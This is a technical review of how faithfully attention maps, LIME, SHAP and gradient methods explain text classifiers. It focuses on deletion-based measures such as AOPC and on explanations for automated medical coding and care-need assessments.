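Edin and colleagues applied this normalization to twelve public models and eight attribution methods. It hardly changed how the methods ranked on a given model, with rank correlations between raw and normalized comprehensiveness of 0.81 to 0.99 on the five sets of longer texts. It changed the ranking of the models much more, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.93. Raw AOPC is therefore good enough for choosing between LIME and attention on one classifier, but not for deciding which of two classifiers is easier to explain, even if they differ only in their random seed.

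They found eleven studies that had made such comparisons. For this reason, Edin and colleagues, who studied medical coding, doubt the evidence from Yoo and Qi and from Li and colleagues that models trained to resist small changes in the input have more faithful explanations.

Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. An exact search tries every order of the words, which is feasible only for about a dozen words. A beam search approximates this by building the order word by word and keeping only the few best candidates at each step, but it still took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens. The number of model runs grows with the square of the text's length, so a 6,000-token discharge summary would take about 23 hours for one code, even if each run took no longer. For news articles, the search had to keep 200 times as many candidates as for the other texts.

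### The circularity objection

A deletion test is itself a way of scoring words. Occlusion gives the top rank to the word whose removal lowers the probability most, so no method can beat it on the first step. Searching for the deletion order with the highest possible AOPC also produces a ranking of all the words, and that ranking would get a perfect score. Edin and colleagues cite Zhou and Shah (2022) and Ju and colleagues (2023) for the resulting objection that these measures may show how much a method resembles deletion rather than how faithful it is.

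LIME and SHAP compute their scores from masked copies of the text, which gives them a built-in advantage over attention maps in the test. The advantage is probably larger if the test masks words the same way they do. In *Normalized AOPC*, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and the test all replace a word with a mask token.

Contrast-CAT, from Han and colleagues, keeps only the attribution maps that do best in a deletion test. Its average AOPC on four sets of reviews was 0.696, compared with 0.534 for the best competitor. Most of that lead comes from the deletion filter, since the average without it was 0.556.

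*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) goes further in the same direction. It trains a network to produce explanations, using explanations from other methods that passed a threshold on ten faithfulness measures. Part of the training also directly rewards agreement between a word group's scores and the effect of removing it. The paper then tests the network on the same ten measures, and it ranks first or joint first on all twelve of the paper's tasks.

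Deletion tests are still useful. An auditor may want to know whether the model would still assign a code if the hospital's letterhead were removed, and a method that answers this well deserves credit. Deletion-based methods also don't always score best, as some of the results below show. But a small lead for SHAP over a gradient method is weak evidence that SHAP is more faithful, because SHAP was designed for this kind of question.

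### Retraining and training with masks

The deletion test also has the same out-of-distribution problem as LIME and SHAP. The probability may fall because the masked note is unlike the notes the classifier was trained on, rather than because an important word is missing.

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as a solution in 2019, for image classifiers. The tester removes the top-scored features from every training example, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how far accuracy drops. The gaps left by removal are now part of the model's training data, but the new model can learn to use evidence that the old one ignored. Suppose a classifier relies only on the word "pneumonia", and a map correctly highlights it. After the tester removes that word everywhere, the new model may learn to predict the same label from the names of antibiotics. Accuracy then hardly drops, and the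 correct map fails the test. Retraining therefore measures whether the label can be predicted without the highlighted words, not whether the original classifier used them.

Hase and colleagues avoided this mismatch by training with masks from the beginning, so the model being tested is the same one that made the prediction. But this training produces a different classifier from the one that would otherwise have gone into use. Comparing raw AOPC before and after such training would also mean comparing different models, and the study by Hase and colleagues is one of the eleven that Edin and colleagues list.

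Both repairs make the masked text less strange, but neither answers the objection that the test is circular, because both still grade explanations by removing words. The other common measures also remove words. Decision-flip tests count how many words must be removed before the label changes. Sensitivity-n requires the scores of the removed words to add up to the change in output, which Edin and colleagues point out can be impossible. If either of two words is enough for an output of 1, removing one changes nothing, so each score must be 0. But removing both lowers the output by 1, so the two scores must also add up to 1.

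Han and colleagues ran one check that involves no deletion. They compared a method's ranking of the words for one label with its ranking for another, reasoning that different labels should have different evidence. Raw attention and attention rollout had a rank correlation of 1.00 on all four review datasets because they give every label the same map. Grad-SAM, which weights attention by its positive gradients, had rank correlations from 0.08 to 0.28. A method that fails this check is not giving label-specific explanations, though one that passes may still be unfaithful. Researchers can also test faithfulness without deletion by planting a known pattern in the training data.

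### SHAP, gradients and attention on BERT

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020), the best-known early comparison for text, found that gradient-based methods did best overall. Newer studies cover attention and more recent hybrid methods.

Eggen and colleagues compared methods on three BERT classifiers, one each for sentences from film reviews (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDb) and news topics (AG News). They calculated Shapley values for several games built from attention weights. In the simplest game, a group of words is worth the total attention that the classification token gives them. Each word's Shapley value is then its attention weight times a constant, so the first attention row in the table is an ordinary attention map averaged over all layers and heads. The second attention row multiplies each weight by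 its positive gradient before averaging.

| Method | SST-2 comp. | SST-2 suff. | IMDb comp. | IMDb suff. | AG News comp. | AG News suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.070 | 0.279 | 0.039 | 0.302 | 0.020 | 0.296 |
| Attention of the classification token | 0.134 | 0.221 | 0.133 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.208 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.152 | 0.191 | 0.115 | 0.229 | 0.086 | 0.201 |
| The same attention times positive gradient | 0.227 | 0.153 | **0.236** | 0.208 | 0.144 | 0.170 |
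| SHAP | 0.219 | **0.149** | 0.178 | **0.179** | **0.163** | **0.160** |

The published formula caps comprehensiveness at 0.6, so these scores are better than they look. Pure attention does better than random scores but worse than SHAP in every comparison. Multiplying the classification token's attention by the gradient closes most of the gap with SHAP, and on SST-2 the remaining difference is within the margin of error. This method needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model.

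Grad-SAM, which averages over the rows of all positions, does clearly worse than the version that uses only the classification token's row. The choice of row matters here about as much as adding the gradient, though many papers treat it as a detail.

On IMDb, gradient-weighted attention is better at finding words whose removal hurts the prediction, while SHAP is better at finding words that preserve it. SHAP also scores higher on a third measure, how often the label stays the same when only the top 20% of tokens are kept (an F1 of 0.859 against 0.812).

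Eggen and colleagues may have lowered SHAP's score by ranking words by absolute value. A word that SHAP marks as strong evidence against the label is then removed early, which raises the label's probability. In the note "no chest pain", for example, the words' Shapley values for a cardiac complaint are −0.283, 0.167 and 0.217. Ranking by absolute value removes "no" first, the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.90, and the AOPC is −0.233. Ranking the same values with their signs removes "pain" first and gives an AOPC of 0.067, the highest that any order can reach for this note. Gradient-weighted attention with the negative derivatives set to zero never assigns a negative score, so it avoids this problem.

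Eggen and colleagues defend attention's weak results by noting that these measures are based only on the model's output, while attention weights describe how tokens exchange information inside the model. That is a fair description of attention, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why a note got a particular label.

### Raw attention and rollout

Han and colleagues tested more ways of using attention on BERT, but did not test LIME or SHAP. The table averages their results over the Amazon, Yelp, SST-2 and IMDb reviews. Each value is the area under a curve that plots the drop in probability against the share of tokens removed, from 10% to 90%. The value should be high when the top-scored tokens are removed first and low when the lowest-scored tokens are removed first.

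| Method | Highest scores first | Lowest scores first |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, final layer | 0.389 | 0.158 |
| Attention rollout | 0.319 | 0.199 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.292 | 0.162 |
| Relevance scores with attention gradients | 0.456 | 0.107 |
| AttCAT (attention, activations and gradients) | 0.526 | 0.116 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.696 | 0.075 |
| Attention times gradient, sign kept | 0.071 | 0.689 |

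Rollout was meant to improve on raw attention by tracing attention back to the input, but it does worse on average in this study. However, the two are about equal on IMDb with the highest scores first, and rollout is ahead on AG News (0.300 against 0.268). Grad-SAM does worse than raw attention in this study, while Eggen and colleagues found that it did better than the classification token's attention on SST-2 but worse on comprehensiveness for IMDb reviews.

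The scores in the last row look more like the result of a reversed sign than of a useless method. Removing words from the lowest score up is the same as reversing the ranking and removing them from the top, so the reversed method would score 0.689 and 0.071, practically level with Contrast-CAT. The first column alone would not show this. Liu and colleagues had found that multiplying attention by the gradient almost always gave the top token the right sign.

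Changing the model can also reverse a ranking. On GPT-2 with IMDb reviews, raw attention scored 0.163 and AttCAT only 0.043 with the highest scores first. With the lowest scores first, AttCAT scored 0.679, so its ranking too was nearly reversed. Since AOPC has different limits for each model, these numbers can show which method did better on GPT-2 but not whether GPT-2 is harder to explain than BERT.

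### LIME and KernelSHAP

*Normalized AOPC* compares eight explanation methods, including attention maps, LIME and KernelSHAP. DecompX, which tracks each token's contribution through every component of the transformer rather than using only the attention weights, did best overall. LIME and integrated gradients appeared to do better on the SNLI dataset, where the classifier judges whether one sentence implies another. Some models remained hard to explain even after normalization. On longer Yelp reviews, DecompX reached a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on the same film reviews.

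Guo and colleagues report separate results for each of their ten measures, which shows how much the choice of measure matters. The table gives scores for four methods on a transformer trained on IMDb reviews. The deletion score is the average predicted probability as the top-scored words are removed, so lower is better. The insertion score starts from a blank text and adds the top-scored words first, so higher is better.

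| Method | Deletion score | Insertion score | Average rank over ten measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.210 | 0.760 | 3.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.307 | 0.766 | 5.6 |
| LIME | 0.638 | 0.817 | 6.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.655 | 0.819 | 5.5 |

KernelSHAP has the worst deletion score and the best insertion score of the nine methods in the full comparison. Across all ten measures, it is best on three and worst on three. An average rank hides this variation and also counts some evidence more than once. The region perturbation measure is the average fall in probability as the top words are removed, which equals the starting probability minus the deletion score. For every method in the table, region perturbation and the deletion score add up to between 0.93 and 0.95. A third measure expresses the same fall as a ratio, so a method that does badly at deletion gets three bad ranks for the same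 weakness.

A simpler reason not to judge LIME and KernelSHAP by these results is that Guo and colleagues gave each method only ten masked copies per text, too few to determine separate scores for a review of up to 200 tokens. Even with 25 copies, repeated runs of KernelSHAP hardly agreed with one another in Yang and colleagues' study. Occlusion masks every token once, so it had far more information.

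*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (November 2026) reports more favourable results. On 100 texts and a model with 0.8 billion parameters, LIME, KernelSHAP and a variant, S1-SHAP, all scored better on comprehensiveness and sufficiency than leaving out one word at a time. This is some evidence against the strong form of the circularity objection, because leaving out one word at a time is the method most like the test, yet only random scores did worse. The result also fits the fact that single deletions miss evidence that a text repeats.

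How words were removed affected the scores but not this order. On a task about how two sentences relate, replacing words with mask tokens instead of deleting them lowered KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness from 0.658 to 0.584. That drop is larger than many of the improvements papers report between methods.

The ranking of the three leading methods depended on whether the fall was measured in probability or in log-odds (logits), which magnify changes close to 0 or 1. Where the model was moderately confident, LIME and KernelSHAP had slightly higher comprehensiveness in probability than S1-SHAP. On a clinical triage task, where the model's probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, S1-SHAP scored better than KernelSHAP in log-odds and had the best sufficiency of the three, at −0.124. A negative sufficiency means the model was more confident when given only the top-scored words than when given the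 whole note.

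## Medical coding: the three methods on one model

Edin and colleagues ran attention, LIME and KernelSHAP on the same trained coding model, which makes theirs the most direct clinical comparison of the three. In earlier studies of medical coding, people mostly judged whether the highlighted text looked right. Most published faithfulness scores come from reviews and news articles. A discharge summary is several times longer, and the evidence for a code may be only two words.

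### Ratings by physicians and annotators

Mullenbach and colleagues asked a physician to rate phrases that four methods had picked from 100 discharge summaries. The physician saw each phrase with the code it was meant to explain. The physician rated the phrase with the most attention in CAML as informative in 46 cases and highly informative in 22. Logistic regression produced 41 phrases rated informative, and a convolutional network without label-wise attention produced 36.

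The fourth method had 48 informative phrases, two more than CAML, although CAML had more phrases rated highly informative than any other method. The fourth method used no classifier. It picked the four-word phrase most similar to the code's official description, so its phrases could not explain how any model had reached its decision. The physician's ratings therefore measured only how plausible the phrases were as explanations.

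Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, tried to make explanations both faithful and plausible by imitating the classifier with a simpler model. For each code, they trained a linear model on word counts to reproduce the probabilities of DR-CAML, a variant of CAML, and used the linear model's coefficients as word scores. LIME also fits a linear model to a classifier's outputs, but on masked copies of one document. Their model is trained on complete summaries, so it avoids unnatural inputs. However, it gives a word the same score in every document, so "pneumonia" counts as evidence even after "no".

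On new summaries, the imitation's outputs correlated with DR-CAML's at 0.79. Its yes-or-no decisions matched DR-CAML's much less closely (a micro-F1 of 0.42), which Wood-Doughty and colleagues attribute to outputs that are not proper probabilities. Its phrases were plausible in 65 of 99 cases, compared with 48 for DR-CAML's attention.

Those last ratings came from a small classifier, not a physician. Wood-Doughty and colleagues trained it to predict what the physician would have said, because the records of the 2018 study no longer showed which method had produced which phrase. The classifier was right 67% of the time. Rejecting every phrase would have been right 58% of the time, since the physician had accepted about 42% of them. Once they allowed for this uncertainty, the range for the imitation (39 to 59) overlapped with the range for DR-CAML (34 to 52).

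In *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022) had human raters sort the phrases into highly informative, informative and irrelevant. They also trained a linear model to imitate a neural one, and according to Edin and colleagues its explanations were no better than attention. Kim and Deng's coding system predicted codes more accurately than human coders, but the paper concluded that using it still required professional coders because the explanations were not good enough to replace the coders' expertise.

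According to Edin and colleagues, no earlier coding study had tested whether attention was faithful.

### The MDACE evidence spans

The comparison became practical in 2023, when Cheng and colleagues released MDACE. For this dataset, professional coders recoded the records of 302 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III and marked the text that justified each code. According to Beckh and colleagues, one team was instructed to mark enough evidence to justify each code, and the other to mark all the evidence it could find in a subset of the records.

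The two teams agreed less than Beckh and colleagues had expected. The teams assigned the same code to the same note 331 times, but the second team marked all the words the first had marked as evidence, plus others, in only 55 of these cases. This count excludes cases in which both teams marked exactly the same words. Even a method that highlighted evidence perfectly would therefore score differently against each team's annotations.

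The codes also differ from the ones the hospital had assigned. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) reports an average overlap of only 37% per document. When PLM-ICD was trained on the hospital's codes, 78% of its eight most confident codes were correct on the usual test set, but only 55% were correct on MDACE.

Edin and colleagues reduced this problem by adding MDACE documents to the training data. They used only discharge summaries, with the first team's evidence, and split them into 181 for training, 60 for tuning and 61 for testing. The test documents contain 586 evidence spans. Their classifier, PLM-CA, computes a separate row of attention weights for each code. It reached a micro-F1 of 67.7 on the test documents.

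### Faithfulness over ten seeds

Edin and colleagues trained the model ten times with different random seeds and explained each copy separately. They measured comprehensiveness by masking up to 100 of the highest-scored tokens, and sufficiency by masking everything except up to 100 of those tokens. They expressed each fall in a code's probability as a share of the original probability and counted any rise as zero. If a code's probability starts at 0.90, a comprehensiveness of 0.82 means that the probability averages about 0.16 during the masking.

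The last two columns of the table concern plausibility. F1 compares the tokens that score above a cut-off with those in the evidence spans. Edin and colleagues used the tuning documents to choose each method's cut-off. An explanation is empty if no token scores above the cut-off. The figures after ± are standard deviations across seeds.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | F1 with evidence spans | Empty |
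|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.03 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.08 | 0.4 ± 0.1 | 64.7% |
| Attention | 0.82 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.07 | 36.6 ± 5.3 | 21.1% |
| Attention × size of its gradient | 0.77 ± 0.07 | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 34.8 ± 5.0 | 16.0% |
| Attention rollout | 0.39 ± 0.02 | 0.47 ± 0.08 | 3.1 ± 0.2 | 0.0% |
| Input×Gradient | 0.75 ± 0.01 | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 31.6 ± 1.2 | 9.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 0.19 ± 0.04 | 31.9 ± 3.2 | 5.2% |
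| DeepLIFT | 0.76 ± 0.02 | 0.18 ± 0.03 | 31.2 ± 1.5 | 9.1% |
| AttInGrad | 0.86 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.05 | 41.5 ± 3.2 | 3.0% |

Attention did better here than its reputation suggests. Masking its top tokens lowered the probability more than masking those of any gradient method. But when the model saw only the top tokens, the probability fell by 29% with attention's selection and by 17% with Input×Gradient's. Attention therefore finds tokens that matter but misses others that the model needs. None of these methods scores words by masking them, so the objection that deletion tests favour deletion methods largely doesn't apply here.

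AttInGrad, which multiplies attention by Input×Gradient, had the best comprehensiveness and by far the best overlap with the coders' evidence. It had slightly worse sufficiency than the gradient methods.

Rollout did badly on every measure except how often it produced empty explanations. It spread the scores so widely that only 1.7% of the tokens it highlighted were evidence, and it still missed three quarters of the evidence.

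Li and colleagues ran a related test of attention on the original PLM-ICD. When they kept only the 200 tokens with the most attention, 11% to 16% of the text, the precision of the model's top codes fell by 10% for the 50 most frequent codes and by 25% for the full set. Removing those tokens instead hurt PLM-ICD less than an older recurrent model with the same kind of attention layer. Li and colleagues think the pretrained encoder is better at using the remaining evidence. Text that mentions a diagnosis repeatedly could still contain such evidence after the removal.

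### LIME and KernelSHAP on one seed

LIME and KernelSHAP took about 45 minutes per document on an A100, a powerful data-centre GPU. At that rate, the 121 tuning and test documents take almost four days for one copy of the model and more than five weeks for ten. Edin and colleagues therefore ran LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion on one copy, trained with a single seed, and report only plausibility for these methods. The study does not show whether LIME or SHAP is more faithful than attention for medical coding.

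| Method | F1 | Area under precision-recall curve | Empty | Spans with at least one token found | Evidence tokens among top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 38.3 | 33.1 | 14.8% | 55.1% | 41.6% |
| AttInGrad | 39.9 | 35.7 | 2.6% | 55.3% | 42.8% |
| Input×Gradient | 31.3 | 24.2 | 12.5% | 42.7% | 36.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 34.4 | 29.3 | 5.3% | 51.6% | 38.9% |
| Occlusion | 32.9 | 27.3 | 11.3% | 41.9% | 36.1% |
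| LIME | 36.1 | 27.9 | 0.3% | 58.4% | 41.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 21.5 | 38.9 | 29.9% | 34.6% | 35.0% |

The last column is recall: the share of all evidence tokens that appear among a method's five highest-scored tokens.

LIME's F1 was only 2.2 points lower than attention's. Attention's F1 has a standard deviation of 5.3 points between seeds, so the order could easily reverse with a different seed. LIME also overlapped more of the evidence spans than any other method and almost never left an explanation empty, whereas attention highlighted nothing for about one code in seven.

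KernelSHAP has the lowest F1 in the table, measured at a single cut-off, but the highest area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all cut-offs. If both figures describe the same pooled tokens, an F1 that never exceeded 21.5 at any cut-off would limit the area to about 26. KernelSHAP's area is 38.9, so some cut-off would have given an F1 of at least 31. Much of its poor result therefore probably comes from a cut-off that suited the tuning documents but not the test documents. The cut-off also seems to have been too high for many cases, since 29.9% of the explanations were empty.

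Too few masked copies could be the underlying cause. Yang and colleagues found that KernelSHAP's scores vary a great deal between runs even on short reviews, and a noisy score is hard to compare with a fixed cut-off. Edin and colleagues don't report how many copies they used, so readers can't check this. But the scores cannot have been mostly noise, because KernelSHAP's five top tokens included 35.0% of the evidence, almost as much as occlusion's, whereas those chosen by random scores included about 0.2%. KernelSHAP probably ranked words somewhat worse than attention did, and its F1 probably exaggerates the difference.

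### Brackets, asterisks and line breaks

Attention-based scores varied about three times as much between seeds as gradient-based ones. Edin and colleagues traced this to tokens without any letters or digits, such as brackets, asterisks and line breaks. These make up 32.2% of all tokens in the test documents but only 5.8% of those inside evidence spans. In some copies of the model, many of the top five tokens by attention were of this kind, and those copies had the worst attention maps by both F1 and comprehensiveness. For Input×Gradient, the share of such tokens varied less and was unrelated to comprehensiveness.

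They attribute this to the encoder storing information about the surrounding words at these positions, where the last attention layer collects it. Training rewards correct codes regardless of where the model stores information, so the location can change from one run to the next. This would also fit attention's weak sufficiency. If the information about "pneumonia" is stored at a full stop, keeping the full stop while masking "pneumonia" leaves the model with very little information.

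Setting the scores of these tokens to zero raised attention's F1 from 36.5 to 40.2 and AttInGrad's from 41.5 to 42.4, while Input×Gradient hardly changed. AttInGrad's lead over attention fell from 5.0 to 2.2 points, so more than half of it came from giving less weight to punctuation. A hospital that uses attention maps could easily apply this filter. But Edin and colleagues report its effect only on plausibility, and deleting the score of a line break does not show which word's content the model had stored there.

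The seed also affects how reliable such comparisons are. When Edin and colleagues retrained the models without MDACE and tested them on 242 documents, attention's standard deviation fell from 5.3 to 2.7. For models trained with a penalty on large input gradients, it fell from 5.9 to 1.1, apparently because none of the ten new copies happened to be bad.

### Training attention on evidence spans

Cheng and colleagues had already proposed a more expensive way to improve the maps, which was to train the attention weights to match the coders' evidence spans. An extra term in the training objective penalizes the model when a code's weights fall outside the marked text. In Edin and colleagues' replication, this training raised attention's F1 from 36.6 to 42.2 and reduced empty explanations from 21.1% to 13.5%.

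The extra training barely changed the scores of the explanation methods other than attention. Input×Gradient's F1 was 31.6 without the training and 32.0 with it, and integrated gradients moved from 31.9 to 32.2. If the model had learned to read the right words, these methods should have shown the change too. Edin and colleagues suspect that the training mainly repairs the attention map and does little to change how the model decides.

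Their own alternative doesn't need marked evidence. They trained models to be less sensitive to small changes or to irrelevant tokens, and explained them with AttInGrad. The best combination, which used training on masked notes, reached an F1 of 41.9, practically the same as attention trained on evidence spans. AttInGrad accounted for most of this score, since it reached 41.5 on the ordinary model. The robust training didn't noticeably change coding accuracy, and with only 61 test documents, its small effect on plausibility is hard to separate from chance.

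Edin and colleagues also report a sufficiency score of 0.18 for their combination and 0.42 for the supervised one, where lower is better. These scores come from differently trained models. The difference may therefore reflect the models as much as the explanations, by an argument that some of the same researchers made in *Normalized AOPC*.

Methods that don't need marked evidence are more practical, because annotators would otherwise have to mark evidence for every code system and every new version of one. The evidence marked in MDACE covers a small part of the more than 70,000 codes in ICD-10-CM.

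### Codes that the model missed

The averages above include codes that the coders had assigned but the model had not. Explanations were much worse for these.

| Method | F1, predicted codes | F1, missed codes | Empty, predicted codes | Empty, missed codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 39.6 | 27.7 | 9.1% | 47.2% |
| Input×Gradient | 33.4 | 27.2 | 4.6% | 20.0% |
| AttInGrad | 43.9 | 35.7 | 0.2% | 8.9% |

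One would expect a faithful method to show less overlap with the evidence here. If the model overlooked "former smoker", a map of what it used should not highlight that phrase. A coder would also not normally see these maps, because the software proposes only the codes that the model predicted. The left-hand column is therefore more relevant for this use, and its results are somewhat better than the overall averages.

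The table omits codes that the model proposes but the patient's record does not support. Coders have marked no evidence for these codes, so no overlap score can be calculated. MDACE therefore cannot show how convincing the highlights are for wrong suggestions, which reviewers most need to catch.

### How near a highlight comes to the evidence

An F1 of about 40 can understate how useful a highlight is. If the coder marked "severe hypertension" and the software highlights only "hypertension", the coder still finds the passage. Beckh and colleagues re-examined the models Edin and colleagues had published, using AttInGrad as the explanation method and measures closer to how a coder uses highlights. They sorted each case into one of five groups: an exact match, a near match (within ten tokens), a partial match, no match, or an empty explanation.

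The best model, trained on evidence spans, highlighted at least one correct token in roughly 80% of cases, but exact matches were much rarer. Beckh and colleagues picked this model from ten copies because its explanations scored best, so a hospital that trained a single copy should expect a somewhat lower figure.

The researchers then read the cases with no match. The highlighted words meant the same as the marked ones in 46% of these cases for this model, and in 53% for the best model trained without evidence spans. Often they were another mention of the same condition. Adding these cases to the 80% suggests that close to nine in ten explanations contained something relevant. That estimate is generous, because two of the researchers, who had basic medical knowledge, compared the phrases out of context. "Obesity" would count as a match even if the highlighted mention came from a sentence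 about the patient's mother.

Beckh and colleagues also looked for warning signs in the highlights. Across all 50 published models, a model was more likely to have missed a code when its explanation contained fewer words. The length of the coders' own evidence made little difference. The finding about explanation length is of limited use to a reviewer because it concerns correct codes that the model failed to propose. It does not show that a proposed code with a short highlight is more likely to be wrong.

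### Language models that quote their evidence

Since 2025, researchers have also had language models write out the supporting phrase. Li and colleagues gave Gemini 2 Flash and other models a discharge summary and one code at a time, and asked for the passages that support the code. To check the answers, medical professionals annotated 150 summaries from MIMIC-IV, a newer collection of records from the same hospital. They marked more text than the MDACE coders had, with about 36 spans per summary and 5.4 tokens per span.

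Gemini's quotes reached an F1 of 37.3 when a word counted as correct wherever it occurred, while the 200 tokens with the most attention in PLM-ICD reached 8.8. This comparison is unfair to attention because the annotators marked about 13 tokens per code, so a selection of 200 tokens that contained all 13 would have an F1 of only about 12. A second comparison used only the 50 most frequent codes and the 50 tokens with the most attention. Attention scored 12.0 and Gemini 31.4. With 50 tokens, attention could have reached about 40, so Gemini's lead is real but smaller than the first comparison suggests.

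Part of the remaining disagreement with the annotators was a matter of convention. When Li and colleagues put five annotated examples for a code into the prompt, Gemini's score for hypertension rose from 32.2 to 66.4 and its score for high cholesterol from 59.7 to 78.2. Without the examples, Gemini had presumably recognised the evidence for hypertension but quoted more or less of it than the annotators did.

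Gemini already had the code when it searched for supporting text, so its quotes do not explain a classifier's decision. It would search in the same way for a code that PLM-ICD had assigned for a bad reason. The quotes may be enough for a coder who wants to find the passage quickly, but as a check on the classifier they have the same weakness as the phrases that matched the code's description in 2018.

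Li and colleagues trained PLM-ICD's attention on Gemini's quotes to bring the two closer together. The overlap rose from 12.2 to 13.2, and coding accuracy stayed the same. They also trained a different kind of model, which tags each phrase in the text with a code, so that a code and its evidence come from the same decision. Its tagged phrases matched the annotators' exact spans better than Gemini's quotes did (26.5 against 18.2). But it was worse at coding than PLM-ICD, with a macro-F1 (the average F1 over codes) of 53.5 against 61.1.

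The eight-billion-parameter model from Zhang and colleagues works without being given the codes, and it writes the supporting phrase before each one. It first learned from 200,000 short phrases paired with codes, and then from only 248 complete documents with evidence. Zhang and colleagues checked its quotes in three ways:

- They searched for each quote in the source. Of all quotes, 98.9% appeared there word for word. The exceptions they inspected were mostly small changes, such as "Macrosytosis" for "Macrocytosis", or an abbreviation written out in full.
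- They compared the quotes with the MDACE evidence spans. The hit rate was 74.5% when one shared token was enough, and 54.2% when the overlap had to exceed half of the combined text.
- They had another language model, GPT-5.1, match phrases by meaning. It found counterparts for 73.9% of the coders' evidence.

The 74.5% is close to the roughly 80% that Beckh and colleagues found for AttInGrad, although the two studies counted differently and used different parts of the records. On this evidence, a written quote is no more likely than a good highlight to overlap the right passage. The quote is easier to read, though, because it is a phrase rather than scattered coloured tokens.

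None of the three checks tests faithfulness. A quote can be genuine and relevant while the model takes the code from something else in the record. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained on complete documents alone coded better if it wrote the evidence first (a micro-F1 of 43.9 against 36.8), so the quotes seem to help. But that gain is an average over the whole test set and doesn't show that any particular code depended on its quote. Deleting the quoted phrase from the record and running the model again would be a more direct test. The paper also compares the system with others that produce evidence, including MedCodER and ICDAgent, but only on the accuracy of their codes.

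While preparing the training data, Zhang and colleagues also had a language model search MIMIC-IV discharge summaries for evidence of the codes the hospital had assigned. It found none for 20.6% of nearly 1.8 million code assignments. Some of these failures are probably search errors, but hospital coders also use documents that are not in the public dataset. Attention weights always sum to one, so unlike the language model's output, they cannot indicate that a summary contains no evidence for a code.

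## Care assessments, trial reports and other clinical documents

In medical coding, attention compared fairly well with gradient methods as an explanation, but the model had a separate row of attention weights for each code. Many other clinical classifiers have no such rows, and their labels can depend on remarks scattered through a whole document.

### Applications for care benefits

In *Explaining care need assessment surveys*, Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues (2025) studied 72,680 applications for long-term care benefits in Berlin and Brandenburg. An assessor rates how independent an applicant is in six areas of life, such as mobility and self-sufficiency, and a weighted sum of the ratings determines the care grade. The classifiers predicted the six ratings and the grade from the written notes. The researchers wanted to learn from past cases which circumstances go with a high need for care,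 not to automate the decision.

The researchers fine-tuned a German clinical version of BERT. The notes average about 1,500 tokens, so the researchers cut them into overlapping 512-token segments, encoded each segment and pooled the resulting vectors. Averaged over the seven tasks, this model reached a macro-F1 of 65.4. A linear bag-of-words model, which uses the words and short phrases in a text but not their position, reached 58.9. With only the first 512 tokens as input, BERT scored 50.1. Merging the levels into three raised the scores to 80.8 for BERT and 76.1 for the bag of words, and the researchers explained these three-level models.

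They compared four methods on BERT: attention, gradient × activation (a relative of Input×Gradient), integrated gradients, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backwards through the layers to the tokens. To test faithfulness, they removed tokens one by one, starting with the highest-scored, and tracked the F1 for the care grade. LRP made it fall fastest by a wide margin, followed by integrated gradients. Attention therefore ranked below both, though the paper shows its result only as a curve and gives no number for the gap. With all tokens removed, every method ended at an F1 of about 0.35, because the classifier could then use only the length of the text.

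Attention may have done worse here because of the model's design. The weights in each segment sum to one, so a segment of routine remarks gets as much total attention as the segment that decides the grade. The pooling step determines how much each segment counts, and the attention weights inside the encoder don't show that. The attention map also doesn't distinguish between the seven tasks. The coding model PLM-CA avoids both problems with a separate row of attention weights for each code.

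Şerbetci and colleagues left out LIME because their bag-of-words model was already interpretable, and they did not test SHAP. Their result counts against plain attention in a pooled encoder, but it doesn't show how LIME or SHAP would have performed.

### From single documents to lists of phrases

To learn about the whole archive, Şerbetci and colleagues turned scores for single documents into lists of typical phrases. They added up the scores of each word's pieces, then averaged the word scores over every phrase of one to three words, ignoring stop words. They dropped negative scores, because a phrase may score negatively for one task only because it is evidence for another.

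Averaging each phrase's score over the documents in which it has one produced lists almost entirely of phrases that occur once, such as "decubiti left heel". Setting a minimum frequency did not help, because the top phrases then occurred exactly the minimum number of times.

A method from van der Linden and colleagues worked better. It pools a phrase's positive scores over all documents and reduces the total if the phrase matters to many tasks at once. If $S_{tj}$ is the pooled score of phrase $j$ for task $t$, and $p_{tj}$ is the share of the phrase's importance that falls on that task, then

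$$I_{tj} = \left(1 - \frac{H_j - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right) S_{tj}, \qquad H_j = -\sum_t p_{tj} \ln p_{tj}$$

$H_j$ is the entropy of the shares, which is zero when one task has the entire share and largest when all seven tasks have equal shares. If the phrases in the collection cover that full range, a phrase that matters to only one task keeps its whole score, one split evenly between two tasks keeps 64%, and one spread evenly over all seven keeps none of it.

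One of the researchers judged each method's top 20 phrases for each of the seven tasks, or 140 phrases per method. The last column gives the average number of times a listed phrase occurs in the collection.

| Method | Right task | Wrong task | Irrelevant | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, entropy-weighted | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 3,383 |
| LRP, entropy-weighted | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 6,067 |
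| LRP, simple average | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, simple average | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Bag of words, entropy-weighted | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 6,429 |
| Bag of words, coefficients × average input | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 8,801 |

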